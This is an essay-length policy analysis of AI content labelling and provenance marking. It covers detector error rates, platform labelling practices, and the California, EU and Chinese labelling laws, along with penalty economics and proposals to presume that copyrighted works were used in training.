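Classifiers can examine posts that never had a mark or have lost it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes Pinterest as saying that it reads metadata and also runs classifiers on images without obvious markers. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in November that X was testing automatic tags.

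Classifiers face the same problem as the teacher who checked essays for a watermark, on a much larger scale. Take a million posts, 5% of them made by AI, and a classifier that catches 95% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It flags 47,500 of the 50,000 AI posts and 9,500 of the 950,000 human posts. Of the 57,000 flagged posts, one in six is therefore human work. In general, the share of flags that are wrong is

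W = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + dp)

where p is the share of posts that AI made, d the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of human posts that it wrongly flags.

| AI share of a million posts | AI posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 20% | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4% |
| 40% | 380,000 | 6,000 | 1.6% |

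The last two rows are close to estimates that the detection company GPTZero published this month, which put the AI share at about 20% of social media posts overall and twice that on LinkedIn (Hutchinson, 2026, *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*). GPTZero sells detectors, and its estimate depends on how accurate they are. If it is roughly right, a flag is now much more likely to be correct than it would have been when AI posts were rare. But the number of people wrongly flagged falls only from 9,900 in the first row to 6,000 in the last.

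A false-alarm rate of 1% is realistic for some text detectors. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and a free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels and product reviews. They had four AI models write matching passages and set each detector's threshold where it best separated the human passages from the AI ones. The ranges below cover the different kinds of writing.

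| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0–0.8% | 0–2% |
| OriginalityAI | 0–2.2% | 0–4.5% |
| GPTZero | 0–2.4% | 0–7% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 31–78% | 0.5–51% |

Choosing thresholds on the same passages used to test the detectors makes them look more accurate than they are. At a fixed threshold in the middle of the scale, OriginalityAI missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

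Social media posts are also harder to judge because they are short. On passages of fewer than 50 words, GPTZero's false alarm rate reached 3.3% for one kind of writing and Pangram's reached 2.5%, while OriginalityAI returned no score for some passages. If AI wrote 5% of posts and a detector caught 95% of those while falsely flagging 3.3% of human posts, about 40% of its flags would be wrong.

Some of these detectors are easy to evade. After Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to look human, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages.

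In a newer test, the research group Epoch AI used the versions of the three commercial detectors available in June 2026. Of 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 known authors, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), mostly fiction. When Epoch AI gave three recent models a simple prompt, the detectors missed at most 1% of the results. When it showed the models five passages by an author and asked for something in the same style, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18%. For scientific writing, they missed 24% to 29%. Nobody paraphrased or edited the text by hand.

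A detector that made no errors in 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. On the million posts above, that would mean up to 5,700 wrongly flagged people. The uncertainty is even larger because each author supplied five passages.

These studies cover text, while most of the platforms' labels are for images and video. No platform seems to have published error rates for its own image and video classifiers. Jabarian and Imas suggest a way to regulate detectors without knowing how they work. The policymaker sets the highest acceptable rate of false alarms, and each detector's threshold must meet it. With a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed hardly any more AI text than without it. They also want regular published audits, like bank stress tests. In the 5% example, a cap of 0.1% would cut the wrongly flagged posts from 9,500 to 950, but the platform would have to accept missing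 any additional AI posts as a result.

Guessing is also the most expensive job per post. At the list prices in Jabarian and Imas's study, checking a million short passages cost $1,600 with Pangram and about $4,000 with GPTZero. A platform with 500 million text posts a day would pay at least $800,000 a day at those prices, though a platform that size would build its own classifier for much less. Appeals would add to the cost. If a tenth of the 9,500 wrongly flagged people asked for a review and each review took three minutes, staff would spend about 48 hours on every million posts.

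### What a wrong label does

A platform can also apply a wrong label after reading a genuine mark, as photographers found in 2024. Meta had started to put "Made with AI" on any picture whose metadata contained certain AI tags, even if the tags came from a small adjustment in Photoshop. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), photographers protested widely, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI Info" but kept applying it to the same pictures. Meta could have avoided much of this by distinguishing pictures edited with AI from pictures generated by it.

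Wrong labels now have more serious consequences for creators. On December 2, 2026, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would stop recommending realistic AI posts whose creators hadn't labelled them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that Instagram conceded its systems "may not always get this right". Facebook will also restrict the whole profile of anyone who repeatedly fails to label AI posts.

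If Facebook's detector flags one of the photographer's real pictures of the Senate, she can restore its reach either by declaring that she used AI or by asking for a review, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*. If the review takes longer than the picture stays newsworthy, the practical choice is to declare falsely that she used AI. Viewers would then see a real news photograph with an AI label that she had confirmed, and Facebook's detector would look more accurate than it is. Meta could reduce this risk by restoring a post's reach during the review, at least for accounts with a clean record.

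YouTube handles doubt better because it makes labels permanent only when the evidence is strongest. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* explains that creators can change a label that its detection system applied, but can't remove one if the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has C2PA metadata showing that AI made all of it. Dishonest creators can remove detected labels too, so the detection system mainly catches people who forgot to declare AI or who don't bother to object. Creators also need some way to appeal permanent labels, because genuine videos can carry real AI marks, as California's legislative staff warned about photographs.

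*Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined platforms' policies and found that only Pinterest and Vimeo offered appeals for mislabelled human work. Meta and YouTube have since added them.

### Few firms, with mixed motives

The case for giving platforms these duties is practical. A few platforms distribute much of what people see online, and a regulator can find them and test them with a few dozen uploads. They hold the file when its record is most complete. In the three-stage chain, they control whether marks survive and, to a large extent, whether they are read.

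Platforms also have commercial reasons not to show provenance data. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts that had an AI label. Three of the four platforms they tested belong to companies that make their own AI generators (Meta AI, Google's Gemini and X's Grok), and the fourth, TikTok, shares an owner with the AI video editor CapCut. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, observes that platforms encourage people to use AI while trying to limit the flood of AI content. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on content, wrote in March that Meta "must do more" about deceptive AI content, according to EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps*.

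Disclosure of AI use is rare in advertising, where platforms earn money directly. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports on a study by Resemble AI of Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands. The company's detection software flagged one file in 11 as containing AI media, and two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed it. Resemble AI sells such software and relied on its own classifier. But even if the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of genuine files, only about 340 of the flags would be mistakes, and the disclosure rate would still be close to zero.

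Platforms have a commercial reason to read provenance marks. Users who are tired of AI videos may leave, and TikTok lets users choose how much AI content they see, which requires knowing which videos are AI-made. A platform gains much less from keeping the record on the file, which mainly helps other platforms and fact-checkers, or from showing a prominent label, which may reduce its views. A legal duty is therefore most needed for keeping and showing provenance data, and California's, which starts in 2027, covers both.

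Platforms' own figures don't show how well they do any of this. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, up from 1.3 billion the previous November, but no one outside TikTok knows how many it left unlabelled. EU law requires platforms to submit their moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues found that nobody can filter it for labelling decisions by the four platforms. The data platforms give researchers also leaves out labels, so the team had to collect them from the sites. Requiring platforms to report labels by type and source, and to include them in the data researchers can access, would cost little and let outsiders check the results.

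Even if platforms do these jobs well, they can't tell the photographer what a developer trained its model on. If she posts her McConnell portrait on Instagram, Instagram's servers may record which crawlers requested it, but they have no record of visits to her own website. Meta and Google could answer her question about their own models, but only from the training records they hold as developers.

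## How existing laws divide the duties

California, the European Union and China have each adopted rules that assign duties for the provenance of AI outputs. Separate laws cover the disclosure of training data.

### California's schedule

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, initially placed duties on developers. Legislators extended it to platforms, model-hosting sites and device makers in 2025. Another bill, SB 1000, rewrote the provisions on developers on September 30, 2026, with immediate effect.

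| From | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | AI developers | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that reads it |
| January 1, 2027 | Platforms with over two million monthly users | Look for provenance data, show users that it exists, let them inspect it, and not knowingly strip it |
| January 1, 2027 | Sites that offer models for download | Not knowingly offer a system that adds no mark |
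| January 1, 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders | Record the maker, device and time by default in what new devices capture |

The Act covers fake photographs and cloned voices but not fake news articles. According to the legal site LexBlog, lawmakers included text in the definition of generative AI but removed it from the provisions that impose duties.

Before SB 1000, California's AI Transparency Act applied only to developers whose systems had more than a million monthly users. It now applies to anyone who produces a generative system that the public can use in California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A student who puts a small image generator online therefore has the same marking duty as Google. This stops forgers from avoiding the marks by moving to a smaller service, but the student must spread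 the compliance cost over far fewer pictures.

SB 1000 also reduced that cost by letting a developer send users to another company's verification tool, if the tool meets the Act's requirements, reads the developer's marks and is easy to find from inside the generator. The student can adopt a mark that a shared tool already reads and link to the tool.

Legislators dropped the earlier requirement to offer users a visible label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, worried that visible labels imply that everything without one is authentic, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Because the old label was optional, deceptive users would have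 declined it, so dropping it probably did little harm. Becker's worry applies equally to the labels that platforms must show from January.

Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029. Disability Rights California had warned that marking the synthetic voice of someone who can't speak, for example because of the nerve disease ALS, would present that person's own words as AI content and might reveal the disability. When the exemption ends, the mark must show whether the system is assistive technology, which could reveal the disability to anyone who reads the mark.

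### When a customer removes the mark

Many businesses license a developer's system and build their own products on it. The original Act required developers to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a customer had disabled the marking. SB 1000, as reproduced by CalMatters, replaced that requirement with four steps.

1. The developer tells each customer about its duties when it grants the licence.
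2. If the developer learns that an identifiable customer has changed the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send the customer a notice.
3. A customer that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and to tell the developer which it did.
4. If the customer doesn't report back, or reports that it did neither, the developer reports it to the state's attorney general.

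If a developer learns of a breach at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, it can wait until noon on Thursday to send the notice, and the customer then has until noon the following Monday. The customer could produce unmarked pictures for a week without the developer missing a deadline. The Act sets no deadline for the report to the attorney general.

The Act also states that developers don't have to monitor or investigate their customers, so a developer that never checks may never have to act. Checking a customer's public output would cost little, since the developer could download a few dozen pictures from the customer's website every quarter and run them through its own verification tool. Legislators could have required these checks for the largest licences without asking developers to inspect anyone's private systems.

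The customer can still prevent this breach most easily, since it only has to leave the marking step alone. Now that the size threshold is gone, a customer that modifies a system and offers it to the public probably counts as a developer itself, so prosecutors may be able to sue it directly.

### Platforms and the marks they must read

Under California's 2025 amendments, a large platform must show users whether provenance data is available, which AI system or device made the item, and whether the file has a digital signature. It must also let users inspect the data on the platform, in a downloaded copy or through a link to another site. A platform could therefore put the details behind a link that few viewers other than fact-checkers will follow.

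"To the extent technically feasible", a platform must not knowingly strip provenance data. Cloudflare's image service already keeps signed records when it resizes pictures, so large platforms will struggle to argue that keeping them is infeasible.

Platforms' duty to look for marks covers only data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. That includes C2PA metadata, but probably not a proprietary watermark such as SynthID, unless it leads to a standard record. In the McConnell case, the watermark was the surviving evidence. If somebody posted a similar fake on X next year without its metadata, X might have no duty to look for the watermark. SB 1000 is meant to narrow this gap by requiring developers' marks to be compatible with recognised industry standards. Legislators could close it by requiring platforms to check for any watermark whose developer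 offers a free detection tool that software can use.

### Model-hosting sites and device makers

Hugging Face, the best-known model-hosting site, lists more than two million models of all kinds and can't test each one. The word "knowingly" in the law means it doesn't have to, but it will have to respond when somebody points out a generator that adds no marks. The marking step is usually outside the model weights, so a strict reading could force these sites to remove many open image generators. The outcome will depend largely on whether courts accept that developers have to mark only as far as is technically feasible, and on how durable marks inside the weights become.

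The duty on device makers covers only devices they first produce for sale in California from 2028 onward. If "device" means a model, as the wording suggests, a phone launched in late 2027 could stay on sale without the feature.

The text also requires only the maker's name, the device's name and version, and the time, with no digital signature. Many cameras already record these facts in ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, and a maker might argue that this is enough. If a court agreed, the photographer could buy a compliant camera in 2028 and still be unable to prove that it took her picture.

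The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) describes an earlier draft that would have made secure signing hardware available to other companies' camera apps, banned tools designed mainly to remove marks, and counted web browsers and advertising networks as platforms. The final text omits all three provisions. Leaving out browsers is a significant loss because they could show provenance data on news sites, which the Act's platform duties don't cover.

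### The legislature's reasons

*California AI Transparency Act* (2025), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, sets out a three-step plan: label AI content as fake, label recordings as real, and make platforms show the labels. The first law had left viewers to find and use a detection tool. Most people encounter content through large platforms, so the staff thought "it is both practical and impactful to place a duty on them". They chose device makers to label recordings because there are few of them, so "enforcement becomes more feasible".

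These reasons match part of the least-cost-avoider test. The staff asked who could act on the information, who would respond to a duty and whom the state could supervise cheaply. They didn't estimate what either duty would cost, per picture or in total. The Act still assigns each stage of the chain to the party that controls it. Developers must add marks, and platforms must preserve and show them.

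The staff also justified regulating devices by saying that cameras produce far less content than AI systems, which is probably wrong. Google and its partners mark roughly half a billion items a day, or under 200 billion a year, while industry estimates put the number of photographs people take each year at well over a trillion. The argument based on the small number of manufacturers doesn't depend on this comparison.

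By 2026 the staff described the second step more cautiously, as labelling "a significant portion of real content". This goal is more realistic because older cameras will stay in use for many years.

### The objections, and how they have held up

The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, argued that the 2025 bill tried "to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available". It supported transparency and had published its own standard, but wanted time for the industry to agree on one. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association added that few cameras could sign pictures and that buyers who didn't want the feature would pay for it anyway. They proposed that each maker offer at least one model with signing.

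Supporters replied that each part of the system needs the others. Consumer Reports expected the bill to speed up adoption of the voluntary standards that companies were already developing. The committee's staff pointed to free code from the Content Authenticity Initiative and to Nikon and Leica cameras that could already sign images. Legislators also largely accepted the objection about timing and moved the device makers' deadline to 2028.

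The evidence on platforms since then favours the supporters, as Instagram's rapid improvement in labelling shows. The association has a stronger case on cameras, because of Nikon's security flaw and the weaknesses researchers found in C2PA. The Act doesn't name C2PA, so camera makers may adopt a better standard, but a maker working to a deadline will probably choose the one already available.

The proposal for one model per maker has a serious weakness, because camera companies and publishers would have little reason to stop waiting for each other if signing stayed an optional feature for professionals. A better compromise would keep the 2028 date and add a required security test.

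TechNet's *Floor Alert* (2025), a final appeal to legislators to vote no, objected that the bill didn't settle who is liable when someone later modifies content, or whether platforms are responsible for material embedded from other sites. SB 1000's definition of minor modifications helps with some edits, but neither bill mentions embedded material.

By June 2026 TechNet had moved to supporting SB 1000 if legislators amended it. Its main remaining worry was that developers would have to police their business customers while having "no knowledge of, control over, or intent regarding the specific content produced". The final text lets developers either end a licence or send a notice, and doesn't require them to monitor customers, but it contains no general exemption for business customers. This is a fair division of duties for the mark itself, because a developer doesn't need to know what a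 customer's picture shows to know that it should have a mark.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

EU law divides the work between providers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. Providers must mark the images, video, audio and text their systems generate in a machine-readable form, and make the output detectable as AI-generated. Deployers must visibly disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A news site doesn't have to label such text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Artists and satirists may disclose deepfakes less prominently.

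The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a deployer. A media company is the deployer when its staff or freelancers use AI under its control. A company that commissions an advertisement is not the deployer if the agency decides whether and how to use AI. This protects photographers, because a newspaper that directs a photographer to use an AI tool must arrange the disclosure itself.

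The labelling duty doesn't cover private individuals or platforms that only distribute other people's content. For individuals, the guidelines give the example of deepfakes that people post on social media in a personal capacity. Someone who regularly earns money from posting counts as a professional. The Commission "strongly encouraged" platforms that only distribute content to preserve marks and labels, but Article 50 doesn't require it.

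Encouragement is a weak way to improve how platforms handle provenance records, the stage of the chain that most needs improvement. The platforms that failed to label marked files in the September upload test did not breach Article 50, because they only distributed the files. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent marking of deepfakes among the steps that the largest platforms may have to take against systemic risks. To enforce this, the Commission would have to show that a platform's overall response to a risk was inadequate, which is much harder than showing that the platform deleted a mark.

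Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to complete AI systems, not to models on their own. A developer that releases an open-source image generator must mark its output, but one that releases only the weights does not have to, though the Commission encourages it to do so. A company that retrains a system and offers it under its own name becomes a provider and must mark the new system's output. A person who downloads only the weights and runs them at home for private use has neither duty.

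### The code of practice

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how providers can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. Images, video, audio and text in formats that can hold metadata need two marks, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. A provider may use a single technique if it can show that the result is at least as good. It may also buy the technology from a specialist, but it remains responsible for the outcome.

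The code's second half covers deployers. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes a commitment to place an icon or label where people will notice it, normally inside the content. A label inside a picture remains when an upload deletes the metadata, which partly makes up for the lack of a duty on platforms.

By November 18, 266 organisations had signed, according to a European Commission list (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the marking half and 219 the labelling half, including 56 that had signed both. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the image-generator company Black Forest Labs had signed the marking half. xAI, Midjourney, ByteDance and Luma had not, and Luma's files were the only unmarked ones in the September test. Adobe had not signed it either, although it has promoted signed metadata for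 years, so a missing signature doesn't show that a company fails to mark its output.

Signing the code saves a company money on legal work. According to the European Commission, a provider that follows the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance throughout the EU, while others must prove that their own methods are adequate to different national authorities, which will judge them case by case. The code states that signing isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so regulators can still test signatories' marks.

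The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 only 13 days before the article's duties began on August 2, 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Generators on the market by August 2 had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This extra time applied only to marking, so businesses that publish deepfakes have had to label them since August.

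### China's labelling measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* in March 2025, and they took effect on September 1 that year. AI services must add visible labels to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes that could mislead the public. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, containing the service's name or code and a number for the item.

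Platforms have to check uploads and label them according to the evidence they find.

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The item is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The item may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other signs of generation | The item is suspected to be AI-generated |

The platform then adds its name or code to the metadata, so that the next platform can see where the file has been. Users must declare AI content when they post it. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labelling. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so.

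China is the only one of the three that makes platforms deal with unmarked fakes. This causes more false alarms, because platforms have to guess whether AI made a file that has no mark. If a platform wrongly flags a creator's work, calling it "suspected" is fairer than stating that AI made it, but still casts doubt on it. The middle level is odd because a user's admission of using AI is better evidence than a classifier's guess, but viewers learn only that the item "may be" AI-generated.

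In China, a user may ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label. The service must first explain the user's labelling duties, then keep a log, for at least six months, of who received the copy. The log helps investigators trace fraudsters, but a government could also use it to trace satirists. California bars verification tools from revealing personal information without the person's consent. Other governments could adopt China's platform checks without the log.

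### The three laws compared

| | California | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who marks | AI developers of any size; device makers from 2028 | Providers of AI systems | AI services, visibly and in metadata |
| Who preserves | Large platforms, from 2027 | No duty under Article 50; platforms encouraged | Everyone must refrain from malicious removal; platforms add to the metadata |
| Who detects | Platforms look for standard marks; developers offer a free tool | Providers make their output detectable | Platforms check marks and look for signs of AI |
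| Who displays | Large platforms | Professional users who publish deepfakes or certain text | AI services, users and platforms |
| Media covered | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio, text | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Left to nobody | Text, unmarked fakes, tools that remove marks | Private posts, marks lost on upload, bare models | Proof that a camera took a picture; a public verification tool |

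A person running an account like the one that posted the McConnell picture would have no duties in California. In the EU, their duties would depend on whether the account was a private hobby or earned money. In China, they would have to declare the picture as AI-made, and if they didn't, the platform would have to look for evidence that it was. All three laws would require OpenAI to mark the picture.

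A legislature could combine the best features of these laws by adopting California's duty to preserve marks, the EU's coverage of text, and China's ban on removal tools.

### Federal override and enforcement

Developers that sell in both the EU and California can largely build one marking system. The chairs of the EU working group on marking said California's Act helped them define their rules, according to a statement quoted in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (Office of Senator Josh Becker, 2026). The greater threat to California's Act is federal action. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But that December President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission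 to consider a national disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules.

An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and California was still extending its Act nine months later. The duties on platforms are probably the most vulnerable to a court challenge. Courts have already blocked two of California's 2024 laws on election deepfakes, one of which required platforms to remove or label certain content. The provenance duties are narrower because a platform only has to pass on facts already in the file, not judge whether a post is deceptive.

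No prosecutor seems to have announced a case under the Act so far. The Act had applied to developers for only eight weeks when SB 1000 changed the rules, and the new law ends any earlier suit over conduct it now permits. A suit filed in August against a company for not offering visible labels, for example, would end. Companies with no verification tool, such as the seven that Indicator identified in August, can still be sued unless they have since built one or linked to someone else's. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the Act, so neither the photographer nor Senator McConnell could.

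In the EU, national authorities have had only days to act against older AI generators. The maximum fine for failing to mark AI-generated content is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). China's internet regulator acted earlier, starting a campaign against AI misuse in April 2025, before the new measures applied. The campaign's targets included missing labels.

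From January 1, California's prosecutors can gather evidence against platforms by repeating the upload tests that journalists and researchers have already run. They would also need to download each file again to see whether the platform kept its provenance data.

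## Deciding who pays and setting penalties that work

The party that the law requires to act does not have to be the one that pays. Legislators can let market prices determine who bears the cost, or shift it through shared tools, fees, public money or exemptions, and each choice favours different companies.

### Moving the bill

Suppose a marking system and its verification tool cost $800,000 to build, the price of two engineers for a year. That is less than one cent per user for a developer with 100 million users, but $40 per user for a developer with 20,000. The small developer can't raise its price by $40 while its large rival's price stays the same, so its owners bear the cost or it closes. If legislators let the market decide who pays, customers of the large developers pay almost nothing and those developers face fewer small competitors.

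Shared open-source code removes most of that handicap. If a small developer can add free marking code to its software in one engineer-month, its cost falls from $40 per user to under $2. The company that wrote the code pays for that work, and in return its design tends to become the standard. The main risk is poor maintenance, because a flaw in code that hundreds of developers share damages all their marks at once. A law that lets developers rely on shared code should name who must repair it and make the developers who use it pay for the repairs.

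Companies can share verification too. Google runs a portal that also reads marks from three other companies. This saves those companies money but makes them depend on a competitor that could later restrict the service. Suppose an independent body ran a similar portal for $5 million a year. At a million checks a day, each check would cost 1.4 cents, but charging fact-checkers would discourage checking, which needs encouragement. If the cost were instead spread over the half a billion items that Google and its partners mark each day, it would be about $27 per million items. A student whose generator made 100,000 pictures would owe less than $3.

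A charge per marked item lets developers pay less by marking less. A fee based on revenue avoids this. It takes the same share from large and small developers, and customers and shareholders split the cost. The EU already charges the largest platforms a yearly fee for their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of their worldwide net income. A similar fee could pay for inspecting developers' records.

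Mistral's chief executive has called for a levy to compensate creators, according to Woollacott's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. If developers owe the same amount whatever they train on, the levy gives them no incentive to keep training records. Without those records, whoever distributes the money has to guess whose work the models used. In a statement published by the writers' society SGDL (2026), French rights holders called a compensation scheme completely unrealistic and a way around the principles of permission, payment and transparency.

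Public funding suits services that benefit many people who can't easily be charged, such as a registry of refusals. It gives no developer an advantage over another, but it relieves all of them of a cost that their products cause, and a later government can cut the funding. The European Parliament wants the EU's intellectual property office, EUIPO, to manage a list of refusals. Fees for registering trade marks and designs fund that office, so unless the EU adds another source of money, brand owners would pay for recording photographers' refusals.

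Exempting small firms moves the cost to the people who have to deal with their unmarked pictures. It also discourages firms near the threshold from growing. Under California's old threshold of a million monthly users, a developer just below the line could avoid the whole $800,000 by staying small. A firm's size is also a poor guide to risk, since ten people can release a model that millions download. A better concession is to let small firms meet the duty with shared tools, as California now does, or to give them more time.

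### When a fine is large enough

A penalty works when the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the cost of complying:

p × F > C

where p is the chance of enforcement, F the fine and C the cost of compliance. California's AI Transparency Act sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. One violation that lasts a year therefore costs 365 × $5,000 = $1,825,000. If the chance of enforcement is one in ten, the expected cost is $182,500.

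By comparison, the system above costs $800,000, and we can assume that one engineer then runs it for $400,000 a year. A developer that considers only money will ignore the law, because compliance would be cheaper only if the chance of enforcement exceeded 44% in the first year and 22% in later years. This calculation slightly overstates the gain from waiting. Once prosecutors sue, the developer will probably build the system anyway, so it will have postponed the $800,000 and saved only the running cost.

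Articles 99 and 101 of the EU's AI Act set a much higher maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In the table, one euro is counted as one dollar and the budget is the same $800,000.

| Case | Largest penalty | Chance of enforcement needed |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation for a year | $1.8 million | 44% |
| EU, turnover of €400 million | €15 million | 5.3% |
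| EU, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | 0.3% |

Regulators rarely impose the maximum penalty. With a penalty of a tenth of that, the developer with €400 million in turnover would comply only if it expected a more than 50% chance of enforcement, while a 2.7% chance would still be enough for the largest developer.

Article 99 caps small companies' fines for unmarked output at the *lower* of the two figures, which is €60,000 for a company with a turnover of €2 million. Even if shared code cut the company's compliance costs to one engineer-month, about €33,000, the chance of enforcement would have to exceed 55% for the expected fine to be larger. In California, the same company would owe about as much after 12 days. California's fine is severe for a start-up but trivial for a company that earns billions, and the legislature could correct this by tying the daily amount to revenue.

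California may also have left model-hosting sites out of its daily penalty, even though the law imposes a duty on them. Morgan Lewis and TechInformed both list developers, large platforms and device makers as subject to the penalty, but neither lists hosting sites.

The chance of enforcement is the product of three chances: that somebody notices the breach, that prosecutors act, and that they win. If these are 50%, 40% and 50%, the result is the one in ten used above. If regular testing made noticing certain, the chance of enforcement would rise only to 20%. The expected penalty would then be $365,000, still less than the $400,000 cost of running the marking system. If prosecutors also used the test results to raise their chance of winning to 80%, the expected penalty would reach $584,000, and the developer would save money by keeping the system running.

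### Presuming use when records are missing

Fines are harder to apply to training records because outsiders can't easily tell when a record is missing or false. A presumption of use works through copyright lawsuits instead. The court assumes the developer used the work unless the developer shows that it didn't.

On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose such a rule. Its non-binding resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), would apply the presumption when a developer hasn't fully met its transparency duties, and would cover both training and fetching pages to answer users' questions. Parliament wants those duties to include an itemised list of every protected work and detailed crawl records, which goes far beyond current law. A developer that lost would also pay the rights holder's reasonable legal costs. That may matter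 as much as the presumption to a photographer who can't afford a single search of a developer's data.

The European Commission hasn't committed itself. In its reply, it promised to "investigate measures to strengthen the enforcement position of rightsholders" and to consider further ways for them to get information.

France has come closer to a law. Senator Laure Darcos's bill passed the Senate unanimously in April 2026, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). In civil cases, judges would presume that a work had been used if a single clue from the AI system's development, deployment or output made it plausible. The National Assembly's committee report on the bill, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), gives examples such as proof that the developer used pirate libraries, a model that recites long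 passages of a book, or output in an artist's style.

Maurel also reports that the Conseil d'État, which advises the government and parliament on bills, found that EU law leaves rules of evidence to each country and that the bill creates a presumption of use, not of infringement. Even if a judge found that the photographer's work had been used, the judge would still have to decide whether the use was lawful, for example because she had not posted a refusal.

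The bill has since stalled in the National Assembly. In June, members filed more than a hundred amendments shortly before the debate, according to *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026). Burnod reports that the committee adopted a compromise amendment on November 18. *PPL Darcos* (Burnod, 2026) reports that President Macron's party and then the far-right National Rally tried to slow the bill down. On November 19, the Assembly ran out of time before reaching it.

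### What each side argues

The Sénat's *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* reports that national talks between rights holders and AI developers produced no shared solution. Maurel adds that licences are almost non-existent outside the press, where OpenAI has a deal with *Le Monde* and Mistral has one with the news agency AFP. He considers a presumption that developers used cultural content second best to full transparency, which only EU legislators can require. He expects developers who might have to prove they did not use the content to buy licences before anybody sues.

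Developers reply that nobody can pick out one work among billions of scraped items. *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion article in Journal du Net, argues that developers can't prove they didn't use a work, and that requiring them to would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. Maurel answers that whoever builds a system is responsible for tracing its data, as in other industries, but that responsibility doesn't make the proof possible. A developer that kept a fingerprint of every training item can search the list in seconds, whereas one that trained a model years ago and deleted the data can't prove that a work wasn't in it. The objection is therefore strong for old models and weak for future ones, so a fair law would cover only models whose training began after a set date.

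Maurel dismisses the fear of more lawsuits because suing is expensive for creators, who have far less money than developers. This argument is less convincing for large publishers and collecting societies, which can afford to sue and would find it easier under the rule. But the rule is meant to lead to some extra lawsuits, since developers have little reason to document anything without the threat of being sued.

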